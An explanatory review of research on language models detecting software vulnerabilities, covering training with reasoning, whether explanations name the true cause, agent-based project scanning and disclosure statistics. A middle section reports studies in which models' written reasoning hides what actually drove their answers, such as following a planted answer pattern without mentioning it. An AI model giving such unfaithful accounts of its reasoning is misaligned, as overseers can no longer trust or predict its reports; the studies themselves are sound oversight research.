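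Too much fine-tuning can also make reinforcement learning less effective. Reinforcement learning only works if the student sometimes produces a good answer, and heavy fine-tuning makes its answers too uniform for that. Starting reinforcement learning after five passes through the fine-tuning data instead of three lowered the final pair score by 9%. In one example, the program never checked whether a memory allocation had failed. The student with less fine-tuning considered that possibility and found the flaw, while the other student missed it.

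### Reasoning or just the answer?

These gains come from the whole pipeline, so they don't show how much the reasoning contributed. To measure that, researchers have to train the same model on the same functions with and without the reasoning.

Nie and colleagues did this with VulnLLM-R. The figures are F1 scores:

| Test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Python, all weaknesses | 0.72 | 0.80 |
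| Python, weaknesses not in training | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C, all weaknesses | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| C, weaknesses not in training | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Java, not in training | 0.87 | 0.73 |

They present this as a win for reasoning, and on unfamiliar material it is one. But the version without reasoning scored higher on the full Python and C tests, where most of the weaknesses were familiar. (The Python test has only 142 functions, so its scores are rough.)

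A larger experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of seven to eight billion parameters, with and without reasoning. They used two datasets with the same vulnerable C and C++ functions. One used the patched versions of those functions as its safe code, and the other used unrelated safe functions. The researchers suspected that models fall into a "semantic trap", learning what vulnerable code tends to look like but not what makes it vulnerable.

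These are averages over the five models, calculated from the published results:

| Safe code in training | Safe code in test | Reasoning | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | no | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | yes | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated | Patched | no | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated | Patched | yes | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
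| Patched | Patched | no | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Patched | Patched | yes | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The third row shows the trap clearly. Models that had done well on unrelated code flagged 95% of the patched functions without reasoning and 56% with it, which Huang and colleagues count as a significant improvement. But recall fell almost as much, and the net score stayed close to zero. The models with reasoning mostly flagged less code and weren't much better at telling a flaw from its fix.

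Reasoning did make the models less sensitive to superficial changes in code. Huang and colleagues altered the test code in seven ways that don't affect what it does, such as renaming the function, adding comments or inserting code that never runs. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points in the models without reasoning, and mostly by about one point or less in the models with reasoning. Together with VulnLLM-R's results on unfamiliar weaknesses, this is the best evidence that training on reasoning makes a model rely less on surface features.

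They attribute the lost recall to the model answering "safe" when it has to write out an argument and can't complete one. To flag `store_name`, a model that reasons has to notice that nothing limits `n`. A model that only gives a label can flag the function because it resembles other vulnerable ones. That works well when the safe code looks different, but fails when the safe code is the patched version of the same function.

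I would expect the training data to matter at least as much, though.

GPT-5.4 was given the label, the type of weakness and the developer's commit message when it wrote the explanations, which makes them rationalizations. Li and colleagues found that such explanations did more harm than good, so they may have caused part of the lost recall, rather than reasoning itself. Repeating the comparison with rejection-sampled reasoning would separate these two possible causes.

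### Why the results differ so much

The choice of safe code in a test can explain most of the difference between a good score and a terrible one. In Huang and colleagues' results, the same models' net score fell from 0.59 to 0.03 when patched functions replaced unrelated ones in the test. R2Vul's high scores come from a test in which most of the safe functions are not patched versions of the vulnerable ones. VulnLLM-R's test mixes patched and ordinary functions.

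Li and colleagues retested both models on their own set of pairs. R2Vul got 3.8% right and VulnLLM-R got 5.1%, both below the untrained Qwen3-4B. The retest was not entirely fair to them, because it used an input format that neither model had trained on and required the true cause, while VulnLLM-R's developers had filtered its training data only by the final answer. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with R2Vul's method, and its pair score fell from 7.5% to 5.4%. Those problems with the retest less easily explain this drop. The security-tuned models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested did no better on pairs than general ones.

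Training only on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions has its own problems. When Nie and colleagues used only patched functions as safe examples, their model learned shortcuts, because a patch often adds just a line or two. Some of the patches also didn't fully fix the flaw, so they added ordinary functions as well. Li and colleagues instead put each vulnerable function in the same training batch as its patched version, so that the student model would learn from the difference. On their full dataset, this raised the pair score from 18.8% to 18.9%.

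## Whether the written reasoning supports the verdict

A model can label a function correctly for the wrong reason, so rewarding correct labels can train it to guess. A wrong reason can also mislead anyone who acts on the model's reports. A developer who reads that `store_name` is vulnerable will probably change whatever code the explanation identifies as the flaw, even if the flaw is elsewhere.

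*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a function that handles connection addresses. The model correctly called the function vulnerable but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was a `strncpy` call that could read out of bounds, and the model described that call as "good practice". A developer who followed the model's review would probably fix `sprintf` and leave the vulnerability in place.

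A verdict is *right for the right reason* if the explanation also names the true cause.

### How often a correct verdict has the wrong cause

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on 114 CVEs (entries in the public list of known vulnerabilities) and their patched versions. Four of the ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. Each model received a function along with related code, such as its callers and the functions it calls, and had to give a verdict and a root cause. A second prompt also named the type of weakness to look for.

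GPT-5 wrote a reference explanation of each of the 114 vulnerabilities from its public description, its fix and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers worked out the cause of 100 of them without seeing GPT-5's explanations, and agreed with GPT-5 every time. GPT-5 had found the evidence for the other 14 conflicting or insufficient, and people settled those.

GPT-5 then judged whether each model's stated cause matched the reference. The researchers checked 400 of these judgments by hand and found that 9% of the reported mismatches and 1.5% of the reported matches were wrong.

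Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with wrong reasoning. Correcting for the judge's mistakes would lower this only to about 29%. The share with wrong reasoning was 34.6% with the plain prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness. Naming it helped a lot with null-pointer flaws but hardly at all with out-of-bounds writes, the type of flaw in `store_name`.

The 30% figure probably understates the problem for someone reading vulnerability reports, because it includes patched functions that the models correctly cleared, which have no flaw to explain. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for under 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct flags had the wrong cause. *DREA* (2026) excludes patched functions by using a "lucky hit rate", which counts only vulnerable functions that the model flagged.

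Many of the correct verdicts must also have been luck. The ten models got 52.5% of all their verdicts right, on a test where guessing would get 50%.

Every model gave sound reasoning on both versions of a function in fewer than 30% of the pairs. That percentage is out of all pairs, including those in which the model never identified the flaw. It therefore doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time.

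### What goes wrong

Lu and colleagues sorted the flawed explanations into 12 types of error. Most involved misreading the code or drawing bad conclusions from it. One common error was to collect evidence for a flaw and ignore whatever refuted it. For example, a reviewer might warn about `memcpy` in the patched `store_name` without mentioning the check above it. Making things up, such as describing variables that don't exist, was less common. Errors also built on each other, as when a later argument relied on a misread branch.

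This fits what Steenhoek and colleagues found in older models, which most often went wrong over bounds checks and null checks.

Even sound reasoning often depended on how the code looked. Lu and colleagues altered 100 synthetic programs in ways that didn't affect the flaw, such as renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. They used an F1 score that credits a model for flagging a flaw only if it also gives the right cause. The average score fell from 0.53 to 0.27 with the plain prompt, and from 0.62 to 0.48 when the prompt named the weakness. The drop varied widely among reasoning models. With the plain prompt, QwQ-32B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.72, and Grok 4's from 0.69 to 0.24.

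### Making each step cite its evidence

Lu and colleagues built DAGVul to make unsupported steps harder to write. It trains a model to set out its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of steps that each point back to the earlier steps they depend on. For `store_name`, the steps might be:

1. Fact: `buf` has room for 64 bytes.
2. Fact: `memcpy` copies `n` bytes into `buf`.
3. Fact: `n` is an argument of the function.
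4. Inference from steps 2 and 3, by following the data: `n` reaches the copy without a check.
5. Verdict from steps 1 and 4: the copy can overflow `buf`.

Facts have to come straight from the code. For each inference, the model has to cite earlier steps by number and name the kind of analysis it uses. A "safe" verdict needs the same support, so for the patched version the model has to cite the new check and explain why it is enough.

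The training resembles the pipelines in the previous section. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 the true cause, had it write explanations, and discarded those that copied the cause too closely. They turned the rest into 8,157 graphs and fine-tuned small models on them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded graphs in which every path led to a verdict, and verdicts that matched the true cause.

They tested the result on 114 functions from SVEN, the hand-checked dataset that Steenhoek and colleagues used. These figures are for the plain prompt, with the false-alarm rate and net score calculated from the published results. Recall counts only flags with the right cause:

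| Model | Method | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | chain-of-thought prompt | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | fine-tuning on ordinary reasoning | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | reinforcement learning on ordinary reasoning | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAGVul | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | chain-of-thought prompt | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

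DAGVul found fewer flaws than a chain-of-thought prompt did, but it raised only 3 false alarms on patched functions instead of 33. That is unusual, since most of the methods so far have been better at finding flaws than at clearing safe code. (The judge excused some flags on patched code as reasonable, so the false-alarm rates are a little generous.)

The test is small, and the same training gave a Llama-based model a net score of only 0.35. About a quarter of the trained Qwen model's graphs were still incomplete. Claude Code and Codex, two coding agents that could look up code elsewhere in the project, had higher F1 scores (0.78 and 0.81) without this training.

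### A misleading comment

An explanation can name the right type of flaw and still describe an error that doesn't exist. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues illustrate this with code that removes an entry from a cache. This is a simplified version:

```c
void evict(cache_t *c, int key)
{
    entry_t *e = cache_lookup(c, key);
    if (e == NULL)
        return;
    cache_remove(c, key);    /* removes entry e */
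    e->refs--;
    if (e->refs == 0) {
        free(e->name);
        free(e);
    }
    audit_log(key, e->name);
}
```

`refs` counts how many parts of the program still use the entry. When it reaches 0, the function frees the entry's memory and then passes `e->name` to the log, which is a use-after-free. `cache_remove` only removes the key from an index and frees nothing, so the comment beside it is out of date.

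The model relied on the comment and concluded that `cache_remove` had freed `e`, so that the next line, which reads `e->refs`, was the use-after-free. Its verdict and the weakness type it reported were correct, but it missed the real error in the call to `audit_log`. A second model, used to judge the explanation, was misled by the same comment.

### Sixty-four pairs read by hand

To see how common such problems are, two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions from SVEN. Every vulnerable function in the set contained a use-after-free.

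| Model | Accuracy | Named use-after-free | Flagged the patched version | Flagged both versions | Made unverifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60% | 16% | 49% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 38% | 33% | 28% |
| Sonnet 5 | 59% | 13% | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 46% | 3% | 74% | 58% | 22% |

The accuracy and false-alarm figures imply that the models flagged between 56% and 69% of the vulnerable functions. But they named use-after-free in at most 16%, so they flagged most of these functions for some other weakness.

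The last column counts responses that include claims the code in the prompt could not confirm. For example, Sonnet 5 cleared a Linux kernel function called `disk_seqf_stop`, reasoning that the kernel always calls it with a valid argument. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from the code Sonnet 5 was given.

Sonnet 5 was also the only model that often cited outside evidence, such as known CVEs. It did so in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but these results don't support that figure.

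### Checking the claims one by one

Hu and colleagues then built VERA, a system that audits explanations without needing to know the right answer. The reviewer has to fill in a structured record instead of writing freely. For memory flaws, the reviewer lists the pointers and the operations on them, and traces each pointer as its memory goes from allocated to freed. The record ends with an assessment of each type of weakness and a verdict.

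A program can check much of this against the code. In the cache example, the record must include a step where `cache_remove` frees `e`. That step fails the check because the code has no matching call to `free`.

VERA makes eight checks. To measure how well they work, Hu and colleagues planted errors in existing records, for example by deleting a step. They then ran the checks on about 9,300 records from six models, including Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8, covering five weaknesses in how programs handle memory and other resources. The last two columns show how often records failed each check:

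| Check | Error it looks for | Planted errors caught | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | invented or missing variables and operations | 53–68% | 51% | 48% |
| Assumptions | claims about code the model can't see | 20–100% | n/a | n/a |
| Paths | steps on a path the record never declared | 100% | 23% | 22% |
| Dead code | steps in code that can never run | 44–91% | 0% | 0% |
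| Coverage | operations missing from the trace | 59–71% | 31% | 31% |
| State changes | changes that the code doesn't support | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| Aliases | losing track of two pointers to the same memory | 17–100% | n/a | n/a |
| Verdict | a verdict that contradicts the record | 100% | 64% | 59% |

(Language models carry out the checks on assumptions and aliases. These were unreliable, so Hu and colleagues left them out of the comparison.)

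Reasoning errors were about as common when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect. Luck could explain much of this. Accuracy in the hand audit was at best 60%, so many correct verdicts were probably guesses, and correct guesses needn't involve better reasoning than incorrect ones.

The models also tended to repeat their mistakes on the patched code. In 44% of pairs, they made the same scope error on both versions, compared with about 25% expected by chance. This fits Cichoń and Dmitruk's finding that verdicts depend mostly on the code the two versions share.

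An overseer can't use VERA to decide which verdicts to trust, though, because it found one or more errors in at least 91% of the records, according to the paper's tables. Some of these errors are bookkeeping mistakes, such as a path label that the model forgot to declare. The checks are more useful for showing a reader which claims to look at.

### Language models as judges of reasoning

The usual alternative is to ask another language model whether an explanation is sound. Hu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, none of which is a current frontier model. They report that the judges missed 86.8% of the errors that VERA found. That figure probably counts individual errors rather than whole explanations. Their table of agreements implies that the judges passed at most 59% to 78% of the explanations in which VERA found a problem, depending on the judge.

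In one case, Sonnet 5's record for `disk_seqf_stop` showed a pointer being set to null and then used in the next step, yet Sonnet 5 concluded that the code had no null-pointer flaw. VERA caught the contradiction, but a judge found nothing wrong.

When the prompt described the eight kinds of error, the judges reported gaps in the trace far too often, in 76% to 97% of explanations, compared with 26% for VERA. But they still noticed a contradictory verdict in at most 5%, compared with 65% for VERA. Like reviewers, judges can change how often they flag problems without getting much better at telling good from bad.

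Both comparisons treat VERA's findings as correct. The judges also read free-form explanations while VERA read structured records, so some of the errors counted as missed may not have been in the text the judges read.

Judges can do much better with structured records. Mistral Large caught at least 94% of the planted errors in scope and coverage, with false flags in at most 2% of cases. That beats VERA's own checks on both kinds of error, although the paper's text suggests otherwise. GPT-4.1 caught only 10% to 44% of the coverage errors in the same records. It is therefore worth testing a judge before relying on it, and structured records make that easier because a program can plant the errors.

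### Why the error rates differ so much

Lu and colleagues found wrong reasoning behind 30% of correct verdicts, while VERA found errors in over 90% of records. Both figures can be accurate because the two studies count different things. Lu and colleagues checked only the root cause, so an explanation that correctly blamed `memcpy` for copying too much would pass even if it misdescribed what `save` does. VERA checks every claim in a record, so a single mistake fails the record.

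How often a correct verdict comes with the right reason also depends on the reviewing model. In SBVUL, where agents could search the project, Pinzger and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting gave the right reason for 73 of the 84 pairs it judged correctly, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for 42 of 59.

Lu and colleagues' root-cause test and the one in SBVUL can also be too harsh, because both compare the explanation with a documented flaw. An explanation that identifies a different real flaw counts as wrong. VERA avoids this problem by comparing the explanation's claims with the code.

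### Whether the stated reason drove the verdict

An explanation can describe the code correctly without being the reason for the verdict. For example, a model might flag `store_name` because it contains `memcpy`, and only then correctly explain which check is missing. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what led to the verdict.

A correct explanation is enough for a developer who only wants to fix `store_name`, but an overseer who wants to predict the reviewer's next verdict needs a faithful one. If the reviewer flagged the code just because it calls `memcpy`, it will flag the patched version too.

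*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a prompt with example multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern on new questions, even when it led to wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

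Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models by putting a hint about the answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Training to reason may still make models more likely to mention hints. In another experiment, described by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, did so only 7% of the time. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that such tests can make written reasoning seem less reliable than it is.

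Written reasoning can be unfaithful even without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of opposite questions, a design much like a vulnerable–patched pair. When they asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. When they reversed the question, it usually answered no again, in one case on the grounds that the places were too far apart to compare.

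GPT-4o mini showed this kind of inconsistency in 13% of 4,834 pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 0.37%. Reviewers give both versions of a function the same verdict far more often, but this isn't necessarily unfaithful, since the patched version may contain another flaw.

There is little direct evidence from code review. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looking for vulnerabilities. The researchers removed a pattern in the model's activations that was associated with a step in its stated reasoning. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random pattern instead. The stated step may therefore have had some influence on the verdict, but the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

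Written reasoning can also leave things out. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that activation probes could rank a vulnerable function above its patched version much more reliably than the models' verdicts did.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes work suggesting that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. If that holds for code, an explanation that follows `n` from a distant caller to `memcpy` deserves more trust than an explanation for a verdict the model could easily have guessed.

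### Using an explanation that may be wrong

A wrong explanation can still help a reader find the real flaw. In both examples above, the model blamed a line close to the flaw. A developer who looked up what `cache_remove` does might notice the call to `audit_log` while reading the rest of the function.

But the developer might also find that `cache_remove` frees nothing and close the report as a false alarm. Other developers may not check at all. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure, even when the explanations were wrong.

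It is safer to treat an explanation as a list of claims to check. This works even if the explanation is unfaithful, because whether `cache_remove` frees `e` depends only on the code. However, the person or program checking the claims needs to see that code. When the code under review omits a function's body, VERA can only warn that it lacks the context to confirm the claim.

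## Searching whole projects with tools

A reviewer that sees only `store_name` has to guess whether its callers limit `n`. If it can open the project's other files, it can find those callers and check. It might also query a static analysis tool, or compile the program, give it a 200-byte name and see whether it crashes. This makes some guesses unnecessary, but the reviewer still has to know what to look for and when to doubt a tool's output.

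### A planner and an explorer

*DREA* (July 2026) uses a strong model, the planner, to do the reasoning and a small, cheap model, the explorer, to search the project. The explorer can list folders, search for text and read files, but it can't run code.

One of its examples is a real flaw in a Python library that manages drafts of records. This is a simplified version:

```python
def publish(self, id_, identity):
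    self.require_permission(identity, "publish")
    draft = self.find_draft(id_)
    self.make_public(draft)
```

The function checks permission before it publishes anything, so it looks safe. The agents work through it in a loop:

1. The planner reads the function and forms a suspicion, here that the permission check may not cover the particular draft that `id_` selects.
2. It asks the explorer for evidence, such as how similar functions check permission.
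3. The explorer searches the project and reports back. The functions that read, edit and delete drafts all pass the draft to the check, and the default rule lets any user publish.
4. The planner updates its suspicion. This call leaves the draft out, so the check only asks whether the user may publish in general.
5. The planner either asks for more evidence or gives a verdict. To call the function vulnerable, it has to describe a path from the attacker's input to the harm, which in this case is a user publishing someone else's draft. To call it safe, it has to explain what protects it.

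A typical function takes about ten rounds. The test set had 100 Python functions with known vulnerabilities and their patched versions, each inside its full project:

| Planner | What it could see | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct pairs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | the function | 0.39 | 0.32 | 19% | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | the whole file | 0.57 | 0.41 | 26% | 0.16 |
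| DeepSeek V3.2 | the project, using the tools itself | 0.73 | 0.64 | 24% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | the project, through the explorer | 0.80 | 0.45 | 42% | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7 | the function | 0.54 | 0.43 | 26% | 0.11 |
| GLM-4.7 | the project, through the explorer | 0.59 | 0.38 | 34% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | the function | 0.42 | 0.25 | 21% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | the project, through the explorer | 0.53 | 0.28 | 30% | 0.25 |

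The third row is the most interesting. When DeepSeek used the search tools itself, it found almost twice as many flaws as it did from the function alone, but its false alarms doubled too and its net score hardly moved. It had to read about 442,000 tokens of mostly raw code per function, while the planner read 88,000 tokens of organized findings. Too much code in view may have made it more suspicious. (The explorer is also a different model, so the split between two agents may not explain the whole difference.)

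The gain is smaller when the model must also identify the right cause. DeepSeek found 41 more vulnerable functions with the explorer than from the function alone, but it correctly explained only 13 more. The test was strict, counting any flaw other than the documented one as wrong.

### Looking for something that isn't there

The planner did best when it could follow data through the program. With DeepSeek, it got 69% of pairs right for cross-site scripting, in which text from one user ends up as code in another user's web page, and 71% for code injection. For access-control flaws, the three planners got between 0% and 20% right. Some of these groups have only a few pairs, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

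If data flows from a web form to a dangerous call, the explorer can search for both ends and read the code between them. A missing protection is harder to find because there is no text to search for. In the `publish` example, the planner got around this by comparing the function with its neighbours, but that only works if the neighbours are protected properly.

With DeepSeek, the system used 37% more tokens on the vulnerable functions it missed than on the ones it found. The missed functions were probably harder cases to begin with, and reading more code didn't help the system find them.

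### Scanning a project from scratch

The reviewer in these tests still knew which function to examine. In a real audit, nobody knows where the flaws are, and a project may have a million lines. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested tools that have to search for flaws themselves. They compared two general coding agents, five specialized detectors built on language models and four conventional static analysers. The study is from January, and they later updated it with newer models.

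Of 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) found 192 and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) found 165. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, found 37.

Many of the agents' misses came from not knowing facts they could have looked up. Large C projects often have their own functions for reserving and freeing memory. In one case, code in a file of more than 17,000 lines reserved memory with a function called `nlmsg_new`. Both agents searched the file for memory functions but didn't recognize this one, so they missed that the code failed to free the memory. When Li, Jiang and colleagues gave the tools a list of each project's memory functions, the number of leaks found, out of 50, rose from 34 to 45 for Codex, from 40 to 48 for Claude Code and from 3 to 28 for CodeQL.

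They then ran the tools on 24 current projects and parts of projects, where nobody knew the right answers, and assessed 6,442 warnings. They judged 5,896 of them, or 92%, to be false. The next table gives the main causes, with the smaller categories added up from the published counts for each tool:

| Cause of the false alarm | All tools | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Treated harmless code as dangerous | 3,734 (63%) | 43 (42%) |
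| Didn't follow the data into other functions or files | 861 (15%) | 20 (19%) |
| Overlooked a check, clean-up step or other safeguard | 543 (9%) | 19 (18%) |
| Followed a path that the program can never take | 401 (7%) | 15 (15%) |
| Other | 357 (6%) | 6 (6%) |

I wouldn't read too much into the 63%. One detector, IRIS with GPT-4, accounts for 44% of that row. Each false alarm was also assigned only one cause, and the procedure checked for misclassified code first, so a warning with several errors went into the top row. The two coding agents produced only 112 of the 5,896 false alarms.

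Access to the project should help most with the mistake in the second row, yet Claude Code still made it. It reported that a Linux function returned without freeing some memory, but the function's caller frees that memory when the call fails. Claude Code could have opened the caller's code and seen this.

Codex raised 44 warnings across the 24 projects, 9 of them false, while Claude Code raised 131, 103 of them false. Codex also did the labelling, so it judged its own warnings. However, people checked a sample of 621 labels and agreed with 94% of them, and that sample should have included most of Codex's warnings.

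Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that Codex was more accurate because it investigated more, making 32 tool calls per warning compared with 21 for Claude Code. But Claude Code made almost twice as many calls in total. Codex has the higher ratio because it reported so few warnings, and nobody knows how many real flaws it did not report.

### When the tool is wrong

A static analyser can give a reviewer information about the code, but some of it will be false. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) measured how false information affects models' reviews. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists each risky operation in a function, the checks that always run before it, and anything that remains unchecked. They gave its notes to models reviewing functions from PrimeVul, and sometimes replaced true notes with false ones.

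A *false assurance* is a claim that a check exists when it doesn't, such as that an earlier line limits `n` in the unpatched `store_name`. A *false alarm* is a claim that an existing check is missing, such as that nothing limits `n` in the patched version. The reviewer could disprove either by reading the function.

True notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about the relevant operations, but only 64% when given false assurances about them. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced recall in four, by 13 to 19 points.

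False alarms did not have this effect and sometimes helped. The DeepSeek model cleared 67% of patched functions when given true notes and 79% when given false alarms. It typically went to the line in question, found the supposedly missing check, and dismissed the warning. When a note claimed that a check existed, the model tended to repeat the claim and move on.

Proving that a check is absent may simply be harder than finding one that is present. To test this, Liu and Gao asked the same model to verify each claim separately. It rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually spot a false assurance when it looked. (It also rejected 45% of the *true* concerns, so some of its success with false alarms was plain scepticism.)

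This suggests verifying the notes in a separate step and showing the reviewer which ones failed. On 300 new pairs, doing so raised the DeepSeek model's recall under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance. Rewording the prompt to present assurances as claims to verify first produced a larger gain of 18 points, but on new functions the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer significant.

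The study also tested one DeepSeek model with and without trained reasoning, at low effort and with no notes. With reasoning, the model flagged 69% of functions, up from 36%. It found 78% of the vulnerable functions instead of 45%, but it cleared only 36% of the patched ones, and its net score was no higher than without reasoning.

### Confirming a flaw by triggering it

The surest way to find out whether `store_name` can overflow is to make it overflow. Before agents could do this routinely, someone had to read the reports and decide which to believe. The security researcher Sean Heelan published unusually complete figures on that process in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025).

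He gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The code contained a use-after-free that he had already found. The model had no tools, but he told it which type of flaw to look for and included the functions it would need. Over 100 runs, o3 reported the flaw 8 times, made a false report 28 times and found nothing 66 times. These figures add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none.

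When Heelan gave o3 more code, about 12,000 lines, it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But another of its reports described a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in which one connection to the server could free a user's data while a second connection was still using it. From that report, he also realized that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. He put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

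An agent that can run the program can remove much of that noise by itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic, where they work, searched open-source software with its Mythos model. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in a short prompt, to find a vulnerability. A typical run went like this:

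1. The model reads the code and suspects a flaw.
2. It runs the program to test the suspicion, adding debugging code if it needs to.
3. It drops the suspicion or refines it, and tries again.
4. It reports either that it found no bug, or a bug with an input that triggers it.

They ran many copies of the model at once. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and each copy then concentrated on a different file, starting with the highest rated. At the end, another copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

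A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a running program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. If it reports an overflow in `store_name`, the overflow happened, even if the model explains it poorly. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, reported 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser after this kind of check, and all of them were real.

The best-known find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code checked the end of a range of numbers sent over the network but not its start. An attacker could choose a start so far out of range that a comparison overflowed and the number seemed both too low and too high. The system then deleted the only entry in a list and tried to attach a new entry through a pointer that was now null, which crashed the machine. Reasoning should help with this kind of problem, because finding the flaw requires connecting several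 facts that are harmless on their own.

The search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It produced only several dozen findings besides the crash, so most runs found nothing. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Running code can prove that a flaw exists by causing a crash, but it can't prove that code such as the patched `store_name` is safe, because the model may not have tried the right input. It also works best for memory errors, which Carlini and colleagues say they focused on partly because they are easy to verify. In the `publish` function, by contrast, nothing crashes when a user publishes someone else's draft.

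### Counting the discoveries

A system can also find real flaws by reading alone. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in Singapore that had found 203 vulnerabilities in open-source software by March 2026. Developers confirmed and fixed all of them, and 118 received CVE numbers. The system judges one function at a time, first comparing it with known vulnerable functions. If there is no match, the function goes to R2Vul, the small model trained on sound and misleading explanations. If R2Vul flags the function, several agents argue for and against the flaw in a mock trial.

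The 203 confirmed flaws are an impressive total, but the search covered more than 127,000 code repositories. The article doesn't give the number of false reports, or how many of the flaws were found by the matching step rather than by reasoning.

Anthropic publishes more detail. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all its Claude models on its disclosure dashboard, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
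|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The 94.2% applies only to the findings the firms reviewed. They prioritized those rated serious, so the other 31,590 candidates may be less reliable. "Real" also includes bugs someone else had already reported or the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Severity is harder to get right. In May, Anthropic reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

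*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, is much more critical. It traces 442 CVEs to Anthropic and finds evidence that attackers had used two of them. It notes that Anthropic's public list marks over 1,600 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. It also compares 217 fixes on that list with all 37,966 candidates, which seems unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. By Anthropic's count, maintainers have fixed about 12% of the findings they received.

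A newer Anthropic service leaves more of the checking to maintainers. VulnCheck's most useful evidence about it comes from cURL, which had ended its reward programme for outside reports. Of the 34 published reports the service sent to cURL, the maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Some of the 19 could still be ordinary bugs, but the confirmed share is far below 94%.

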